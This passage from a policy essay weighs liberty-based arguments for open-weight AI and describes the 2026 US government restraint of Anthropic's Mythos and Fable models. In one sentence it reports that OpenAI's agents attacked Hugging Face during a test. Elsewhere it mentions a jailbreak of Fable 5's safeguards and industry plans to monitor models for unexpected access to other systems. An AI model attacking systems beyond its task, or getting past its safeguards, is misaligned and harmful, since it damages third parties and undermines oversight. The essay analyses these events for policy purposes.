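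If people with opposite policies can both look like religious believers, the resemblance can't show which policy is better. The claim that somebody's views come from a kind of religious faith is also nearly impossible to test, because a true believer and a careful analyst would both say they had followed the evidence, and a critic can treat either one's denial as a symptom of faith. Claims about secret ambitions are just as hard to test. If Krueger founds an organisation, a critic can call it a bid for power, and if he leaves a government post, the critic can say he wanted a better one. It is much easier to find out how much central control a proposal requires, because the people making it usually have to specify this.

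## The liberty argument for wide access

People who want AI in many hands because they value freedom are the most concerned about how much central control a proposal needs. They make at least four arguments, often without distinguishing them: governments shouldn't interfere with what people publish, companies shouldn't hold power over customers who depend on them, officials can't know enough to decide who needs a model, and a few people with exclusive use of very powerful AI could rule everyone else. Someone can accept any of these arguments without the others, and the four support quite different amounts of access.

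### Freedom from interference

The most familiar argument is about what a government may forbid:

1. People may write, publish and run what they like unless they wrong somebody by doing so.
2. Writing, publishing or running an AI model does not in itself wrong anybody.
3. So a government that wants to stop them needs a strong and specific reason.

American judges have come close to accepting this for computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so he needed an arms-export licence to put the code on the internet. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) two of three appeal judges held that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other. They also held that the licensing scheme was a prior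 restraint, a rule that forbids publication until an authority approves. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

People who cite the case often omit that the full appeals court agreed to rehear it, which voided the earlier opinion, and that the government then relaxed its rules, so there was never a final ruling. The two judges had also stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. Nobody can read ideas from a file of a trillion weights the way a programmer can read them from source code. The free-speech argument may be stronger for a model's output, since people use it to write and to learn, but the law on that is unsettled too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

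In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell a similar story about bomb-making instructions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any such instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that Americans have sometimes accepted more government power after a new technology emerged, as when terrorists' use of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance.

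Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, writes the presumption into law. The state may restrict people's lawful use of their own computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. This is almost exactly the reverse of restrictionism, because the government must justify a restriction before imposing it. But a state law cannot bind the federal government, and preventing a pandemic is about as compelling as a government's interests get. Such a law would probably block a careless limit on computing power but allow a narrow ban on one kind of biological model.

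### Freedom from domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. People are unfree to the extent that somebody can cut them off at will from something they depend on, even if nobody ever does.
2. People are coming to depend on AI.
3. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse, monitor, change or withdraw the service at will, and a government can put pressure on the company.
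4. So people should have some capable AI that nobody can take away.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that holding open models back will leave users and businesses reliant on a few firms. The open-weight letter of July 2026, which Microsoft (2026) posted on its website, also calls for Americans to have more control over the technology they rely on. In June 2026, a government order quickly removed Claude Fable 5, including for anyone who had built a business on it.

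Even armies worry that a supplier could cut them off. In early 2026 the United States Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought the government was trying to destroy a company for refusing its terms. But he also thought the department could reasonably have declined to buy from Anthropic, since no supplier should be able to shut off something a military needs in order to fight. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war. A small clinic has more reason to worry than the Pentagon because it has less bargaining power.

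The argument doesn't require access to the newest model, though. A clinic that keeps a good model from last year on its own machine can use that if its provider cuts it off. Legislators could also make providers' power less arbitrary by requiring them to serve every lawful customer and give notice before withdrawing a model, much as they did with telephone companies. Either remedy would address most of the complaint without anyone publishing the strongest models' weights immediately.

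### Knowledge that no regulator has

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because they cannot gather what ordinary people know about their own circumstances. The same reasoning applies to a licensing office for AI:

1. Much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and the people who have it could not pass it all to a central office even if they tried.
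2. Deciding well who should use a model, and for what, takes that knowledge.
3. So people on the spot will usually decide better than the office.

For example, an engineer at a water plant may know that one pump controller still runs software from 2009 and that the plant can't replace it before summer, details no regulator would think to ask about.

Of the four arguments, this may well be the best against detailed permission rules, but it is the weakest for publishing weights, because the engineer could apply the same knowledge through a supervised service. The service fails her only when it refuses an unusual request that it can't recognize as legitimate, as happened to Hugging Face's security team. Attackers also have local knowledge, and some knowledge about danger is concentrated, because the people who have tested a model's virology skills know things about it that its users don't.

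### Protection against concentrated power

Lasting tyranny came up earlier as a possible cost of a global halt. Here the same fear is a reason to reject much milder restrictions:

1. People with exclusive use of much stronger AI could overpower everyone else.
2. Restriction leaves the strongest AI with a few companies and governments.
3. Nobody can count on those few to stay well-meaning, or to keep thieves out.
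4. If most people had the same AI, they could resist.
5. So wide access is safer than restriction.

The best-known version of this argument is Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Howard, who had also argued for releasing GPT-2, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner won't do harm with it. He concludes that the only way to prevent misuse is to deny the public direct use of the model and offer a narrow service instead. But staff at the company that built the model still have the full version, and they can use it to build the next one faster than anyone outside.

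He then considers two futures. If AI's abilities level off, licensing will have been unnecessary and may have helped a few incumbents, which he says people could live with. On his account, licensing does more damage in the future its supporters fear, where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Licensing will then have given AI to a group that could become stronger than any state, and everyone who craves power would try to join that group, bribe it or rob it.

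Howard would instead regulate what people do with models. He would hold people liable for harm, require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and demand safety checks before the riskiest connections. If a benchtop DNA printer turned out to be capable of producing a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. That would be a big job, but much smaller than policing every computer in the world.

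His prediction of a world of "haves" and "have-nots" has aged well; David Sacks used the same words about Mythos 5 three years later. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. That claim has not held up well, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had the system. A test is a kind of use, but a law covering only deployed products would have applied too late. He also assured readers that there was time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks far too confident.

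Howard responds to the danger of misuse by saying that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. That is surely true, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's point about the few who would destroy a city if they could. It would be enough only if the many could reliably stop the few, which Howard mostly assumes.

### The dissident's laptop

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, asks readers to imagine a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has until dawn to plan a protest and needs AI to do it. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and a government can later demand them or a spy can steal them. Billions of people also lack the kind of bank card those companies ask for. With a model on her own laptop, she doesn't have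 to send her questions to a company or have a bank card.

Gladstein says the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists in the past year. They have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. This is his own account of training he helps run, and he doesn't count how many activists benefited or were caught anyway. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need, so for now the argument covers only people with a good computer, which police can seize. But he is right on the main point, that a company can't leak conversations that stay on the activist's computer.

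His article is less convincing as an argument against every limit on open weights. The dissident doesn't need a model with an expert's knowledge of virology, so a ban on publishing the weights of such models wouldn't affect her if developers could remove that knowledge and keep the rest. They might be able to do this in biology, for instance by leaving the relevant papers out of the training data. Knowledge of hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, because building a secure messaging app from scratch requires a lot of knowledge about how such apps fail.

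### Who the machines will obey

In his March 2026 essay, Patel shares Howard's fear of concentrated power but gives a reason to doubt Howard's remedy. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in government, the military and business within twenty years. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. AI soldiers and officials that do exactly what they are told would remove this check. Patel points out that such obedience is what successful alignment would look like, so someone has to decide whether the machines should obey the user, the company, the law or some morality of their own.

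Patel's main example is surveillance. The United States has about 100 million security cameras, and no agency has the staff to watch them all. A model that processed one frame from each camera every ten seconds would process about 3.2 million frames per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the small units that models break their input into) and ten cents per million tokens, that would cost roughly $315 a camera, or a little over $30 billion in total, each year. Patel thinks the price will fall tenfold a year, which would reduce the total to about $300 million in two years. Even if the price fell only threefold a year, the total would be about $1.2 billion after three years.

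A company can refuse to help the government watch its citizens, as Anthropic did. But Patel argues that wide diffusion makes the government's position "even easier", because a year or so later it can run an open model that is good enough to take notes on a camera feed. He would like to think citizens could use AI to check the state as effectively as the state uses it to watch them, but he doesn't expect it, because AI amplifies whatever power people already have, and governments already have the police and the army.

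If he is right, the premise that most people could resist if they had the same AI is false, or at least badly incomplete. Howard could answer that citizens without AI would be even worse off, and Gladstein's activists seem to be better off with it. So open models may be necessary for a balance of power but not sufficient to create one. According to a summary of the essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Patel relies on competition among several powers and on political norms, like the taboo on nuclear weapons that developed after 1945. Norms may look weak next to a $30 billion camera network, but much of this surveillance is already legal, and it has been limited mainly by cost.

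### Other people's liberty

The first premise of the argument about interference is that people may do what they like unless they wrong somebody. Those whom an attacker might kill also have a liberty interest, and nobody asked for their consent before publishing the weights. The argument therefore depends largely on whether exposing strangers to a small risk of death wrongs them. Most legal systems treat this as a matter of degree, allowing people to drive but not to keep dynamite in a flat.

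Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a limit on what companies may release burdens people who have harmed no one. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. This is a sensible standard for fraud or ordinary hacking, where courts can punish the culprit and sometimes compensate the victims. It protects much less against an attacker who expects to die, or who does more damage than anybody could pay for.

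Classical liberals have always thought freedom compatible with a state that has some power. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends one of the smallest states in modern philosophy, yet it would let that state forbid activities that are too risky to others, as long as the people the ban disadvantages are compensated. For AI, that might mean giving a researcher who can't download a dangerous model cheap and dependable access to a supervised one.

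*How powerful AIs get cheap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a government needs its monopoly on force to stop people from making cheap weapons of mass destruction, so the priority should be to make the government hard to hijack. If the state can use force only when enough people in a long and complicated chain of command cooperate, no single leader can easily turn that force on the public. Howard would answer that officials with exclusive use of powerful AI could shorten the chain, for example with the obedient soldiers Patel describes. Both sides want to prevent tyranny, but they disagree about whether laws and institutions can restrain a state much more powerful than its citizens.

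### Weights without chips

Publishing a model gives everyone the same file, but what they can do with it depends on their computing power. Someone with a laptop might run one small copy slowly, while a government with a large data centre can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the full model. This weakens Howard's argument more than Gladstein's, because a dissident planning a protest needs only one competent assistant and doesn't have to match the state's computing power. The minimum cost of using a given capability falls over time, so more people can eventually run it, but the state can also buy more computing power.

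Authoritarian governments can also download the weights, though how much they gain depends on what they already have. China has its own frontier developers, so one more American release probably adds little to what its police can do. A smaller dictatorship without AI laboratories may gain a lot from a free model that can analyze camera feeds, and may be better able to use it than its opponents are.

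American restrictions wouldn't keep such a government from getting a strong model, since Chinese companies publish them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open weights would give up leadership in open models to other countries. Dissidents would then have to choose mainly among Chinese models. Running these offline would prevent them from reporting their users to anyone, but they may have learned to avoid subjects that Beijing dislikes.

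### A thousand defenders and one attacker

A useful test for all four arguments is a model that would help a thousand defenders and one attacker. Most people at first think it should obviously be released, because the defenders outnumber the attacker a thousand to one.

The ratio of defenders to attackers means little unless we know what the defenders are defending. Suppose a thousand defenders all rely on the same piece of software, and each has a 1% chance of finding its worst flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 99.996% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and a single repair can then protect everyone. Now suppose that each defender runs a separate hospital network and has a 99% chance of securing it in time. Each is far more likely to succeed, but on average about ten networks stay open, and the attacker needs only one. The chance that all thousand are secure is about one in 23,000.

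Having many defenders therefore helps most when one success protects everybody. When each defender has to succeed separately, an attacker will nearly always find a way in, and the case for wide access then depends on how much damage one break-in does. If ten of a thousand hospitals were hacked, the harm would be terrible, but perhaps less than the harm the other 990 avoided because they had the model. But a single release of a contagious pathogen could do enough harm to outweigh everything a thousand vaccine researchers achieved with the model.

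| Argument | A hacking model | A virology model |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | Favours release if courts can deal with most attackers afterwards | Favours restriction if one attack could kill millions |
| Freedom from domination | Favours a copy that defenders can run themselves | Calls for dependable access for the few people whose work needs it |
| Dispersed knowledge | Favours access for many defenders, who know their own systems | Gives little support, since few people have knowledge that would help |
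| Concentrated power | Gives some support, since states already employ skilled hackers | Hardly applies, since a pathogen is no use for keeping a government in check |

The test also assumes that the thousand can use what they receive. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that defensive AI helps only defenders who have access to it, the right staff and enough time to respond. If AI makes both attackers and defenders several times faster, a defender who can't use it is worse off than before. The test counts a hospital with no security staff among the thousand, but the release may help only the hospital's attackers.

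### Resilience

Advocates of wide access who take these dangers seriously want to make society less vulnerable to them. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known version of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the response to catastrophic risks.

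Their slow timetable doesn't cover misuse, as they acknowledge in their later essay, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a committee to approve the software. For misuse, they rely on the record of cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to make it crash, have for years found far more flaws than any human could. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders now use them routinely.

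Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this did not go smoothly. For a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they think earlier government action might have reduced the damage. They want help now for schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which have never had proper defences. In biology, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

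They also think nonproliferation makes failure worse. It depends on a single chokepoint, so one cheaper training method could release all the capabilities it was holding back into a society that hadn't prepared. In slides for a talk on the original essay, Narayanan writes that shocks become "much more sudden" when they do come. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a government can both delay a model and screen DNA orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats restriction and adaptation as complements. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent, which is worth doing however far the capability spreads.

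The main weakness of resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, is that somebody has to pay for it and organise it. An executive order can quickly restrict a handful of companies, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among thousands of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor describe American governments as poor at all three. An advocate who opposes restriction today because resilience is better is comparing an existing policy with one that mostly hasn't been put in place.

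### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts most of the case for worrying about misuse. But she objects that nonproliferation has to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever, while the cost of reproducing any fixed level keeps falling rapidly, so the approach can work only for a limited time.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

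She would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for what people know attackers will soon be able to do. Her suggestions, which she offers as a non-expert, include training the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

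A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, and Toner supports limited efforts of this kind. Earlier prediction by evaluators would also lengthen it. If open models trail by four to seven months and evaluators can predict a dangerous skill six months before any model has it, society gets ten to thirteen months to prepare. That is still a short time to develop a vaccine, but it is long enough to buy masks in large numbers.

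*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, though it supports regulating chips. It suggests that controls on computing power may affect when a capability becomes available, and to whom, but not whether it does, so society has to make use of the delay. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that many want a delay of only a year or two. She thinks they hurt their credibility by sounding as if they wanted a permanent regime.

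She acknowledges that the strategy has limits. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She doesn't offer the strategy as an answer to AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She is more open to addressing that danger with controls on chips, which could limit how many developers can build the largest computing clusters.

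### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to influence which technologies arrive first. He introduced the idea in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", according to the wallet company imToken. He called it "d/acc", in answer to the accelerationists' "e/acc", and the *d* stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. The fields listed for his 2024 talk, *The d/acc Vision*, include biological defence, computer security, and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

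Defence and decentralisation are separate requirements. A national firewall would be defensive, but the officials running it could use it against the public. Buterin prefers protections that people can adopt without putting anyone in charge of them. He also warned in a January 2025 essay that superintelligence might be only five years away, and according to Bitcoinist he wanted strong liability rules alongside the new defences.

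His best recent example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification and having a computer check the proof. Such proofs used to take experts so long that few programmers bothered. In May 2026, Bankless reported, Buterin argued that AI could make them much easier to produce, and so help developers ship secure code even as models like Mythos get better at breaking in. A proof rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, so defenders no longer have to find those flaws one at a time before attackers do. But it covers only what someone thought to specify, and most software has neither a proof nor a specification.

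Defensive acceleration also works only if a defence is possible. *How powerful AIs get cheap* includes the objection that this strategy fails if attacks take few enough resources, because too many people would have AI that can design weapons. The objection is much stronger for biology than for software, which programmers can at least repair.

### 1,596 reports and 97 repairs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 bugs with its help. This is a good use of a head start, since the repairs could reach everyone who updates the browser.

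The wider figures are less encouraging. By Anthropic's count, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers by late May 2026, and they had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. If those 97 repairs took two months, the other 1,499 would take about two and a half years at the same pace, but an equally capable open model may appear in well under a year.

That projection is probably too gloomy. Some of the reports must have been only days old when Anthropic counted, and repairs often arrive in batches. The total also counts trivial and disastrous flaws alike. Even so, the figures suggest that AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Someone still has to confirm each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it.

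Users then have to install the patch. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) warned in September that the time available for this has shrunk to "immediately", because AI is good at helping attackers work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes. A browser that updates itself within days may be fairly safe, but a power station that updates once a year is in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

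Supporters of restriction can reasonably cite these numbers to argue for a longer delay. Well over a thousand known flaws are still open, and attackers could use a public model of the same ability to look for them. But delay alone doesn't fix flaws, and if maintainers were fixing them no faster in the sixth month than in the first, withholding the model would mostly have postponed the attacks while everyone else went without it.

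Advocates of wide access can argue that too few people are doing the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected defenders, "important but insufficient". If more maintainers had strong models, they could check reports and draft repairs themselves. But they could do this through a supervised service, so the backlog is a better argument for admitting and paying many more defenders than for publishing the weights.

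Access would still depend on someone's list. Mozilla was an obvious choice, but people at Anthropic and in Washington may not think of a volunteer who maintains a small piece of code used in thousands of hospital systems. Hayek's argument applies to her better than to almost anyone, because she may be the only person who knows how much depends on her code.

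## Government approval of AI models in the United States in 2026

Anthropic drew up the first list of organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview. By May 2026 the White House was deciding whether Anthropic could expand the list. In June a Commerce Department order led the company to withdraw two newer models from all customers. Although the administration opposed regulating AI, it had begun to block access to some models and, arguably, to approve others.

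A prior restraint, such as the export licence Daniel Bernstein needed for his encryption code, blocks a release in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints partly because the public never sees what officials held back, and so can't judge whether the officials were right. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor had to decide quickly, prove its case and get a prompt ruling from a court.

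Licensing restrains developers through a routine process. Every developer knows it has to apply, and a well-written law specifies what it must show and where it can appeal. When officials use informal pressure instead, they ask a company to hold back, and it agrees because they could hurt it in other ways, such as by cancelling contracts. The company is formally free to refuse, but if it agrees, there is no order for a court to review, and outsiders may never learn what officials asked for.

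### Project Glasswing and the order of 2 June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so the company kept it from the public and, through what it called Project Glasswing, offered it to selected organisations that maintain widely used programs. About 50 Microsoft employees received access, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. In mid-May a Microsoft manager told engineers to treat 31 May as the day the rest of the world would have caught up.

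Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to its model, and the White House refused. Officials had no specific power to block a model and no set threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, but its relations with the government were already bad. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

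The refusal also mattered abroad. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to give key European companies access, and Anthropic wanted to agree, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Mowshowitz wondered whether the White House was worried about security or punishing the Europeans. Because the refusal was informal, the White House didn't have to give a reason, and outsiders could only guess.

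Officials also have a conflict of interest. Software companies nearly always want to fix the flaws in their products, but governments sometimes keep a flaw secret so their spies can use it. Dean Ball pointed out in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that state control of a model like Mythos therefore gives power to the only legitimate actor that may want software to stay insecure. He still wants the United States to be good at hacking its enemies. He was arguing against overreacting, though he also thought it untenable to treat all AI regulation as equally bad.

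The White House then tried to set up a more regular procedure. It invited technology executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before wider release, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

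Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days, and to help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days.

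The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless describes it as voluntary in form with mandatory implications. Developers had just seen officials stop Anthropic without any formal power to do so, and a developer that declined a review would have to consider how officials might react.

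### The directive of 12 June

In an essay published on 10 June, Dario Amodei called for a law under which qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the directive followed two days later.

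On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

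The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and about 24 hours of hurried discussion followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

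Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the letter covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American institutions regained access to the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the same day, after 18 days.

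OpenAI went through something similar, but without a published order. In late June it appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. This counts against the theory that officials acted only out of spite towards Anthropic. That theory was plausible because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June directive.

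### What each side said about the evidence

The government did not publish its order, its reason or its legal basis, as Just Security observed that month. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. Anthropic gave its own version on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

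| Point in dispute | The government's account, according to Sacks | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | Grave enough to make a cyber weapon work | Narrow. It exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, already known, that other public models could also find |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It had received only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no specifics |
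| Was an export control justified? | Yes, as a last resort against a company that put its product before safety | No. Applied to everyone, the same standard would halt nearly all new models |

Anthropic's account of a merely verbal warning and Sacks's account of a refusal could both be true, though Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, wrote that they could not. A company that heard about a flaw by telephone and thought it trivial might well have refused to withdraw its best product. Anthropic's statement didn't address whether officials had asked it to withdraw the product before the letter arrived. The two accounts do conflict on how serious the flaw was, and outsiders could settle that if they had the technical findings.

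Anthropic showed the Amazon report to at least one outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm. She said the researchers had obtained information about a handful of vulnerabilities, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Mike Masnick (2026), the founder of Techdirt. More than 80 security experts called the shutdown reckless, saying that comparable abilities already existed elsewhere. Both statements support Anthropic's account, but Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, and most of the 80 experts may never have seen it.

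Anthropic also said that it had spent thousands of hours before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private firms, and that no tester had found a way around them that worked broadly. But it conceded that somebody probably would eventually, and that no developer could currently build perfect safeguards. If that is right, every model will have flaws, so officials needed a rule for how serious a flaw must be before they withdraw a model.

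### Is using a model an export?

The legal argument depended on what a foreign user receives. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore covers ordinary users only if typing a question and reading the reply counts as receiving a release of the model.

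Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export, because the user never sees its weights, code or design. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can question a model millions of times and train a copy on its answers (distillation). But the rules don't treat handing over the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though someone can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

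Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's framework was plausible on its face. Particular answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop controlled hacking tools. But the directive covered two whole models, not just dangerous answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't reach it.

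The provision Commerce chose was also odd. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country, so a software engineer in Canada lost access.

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the directive and that Congress must clearly approve such an important power. It also said that losing access was making its business less viable, a kind of harm that an 18-day restriction can cause before a judge rules.

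### The secret framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They then briefed a few large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and told them it would not be published. The framework reportedly covers only the most capable American models and excludes open ones. Developers that were not briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

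By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the review framework to be published, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defended the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

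It makes sense to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them and a foreign power could learn from them what the NSA can do. But those reasons don't explain why officials would hide which developers are covered, how long a review takes, what counts as a pass, or what happens after a bad result.

The group Protect Democracy sued for the records, and by mid-September the government had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed "very partly". The administration had agreed to produce more, but later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

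On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed another voluntary accord. Most of its detail came at a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by the end of 2026 they would form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they planned to monitor models for unexpected access to other computer systems. They would have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

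These dates are public, which is an improvement on the framework. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and the announced steps concern monitoring inside the companies. None of these steps sets out when the government may stop a release, so it could still issue an order like the one in June.

Congress might write such a rule. The incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Lau and colleagues report that some of those chairs were also lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their committees' jurisdiction. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two bills. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one that would require frontier companies to be able to slow or shut down a model in an emergency. Moran separately introduced the other, which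 would require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Anthropic had already shown in June that it could shut a model down within hours, but the government had no settled way of deciding when a model should be shut down.

### Four readings of June

Krikorian objects to the power itself. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* he says there was no published threshold, no written technical finding, no way to contest the decision and no independent check on it. He also doubts that the order improved safety. An export control can contain something that exists in one place, but OpenAI already sold a model with similar hacking abilities, and Chinese laboratories released strong coding models around the same week. He concedes that the threat may be real and that delay has some value.

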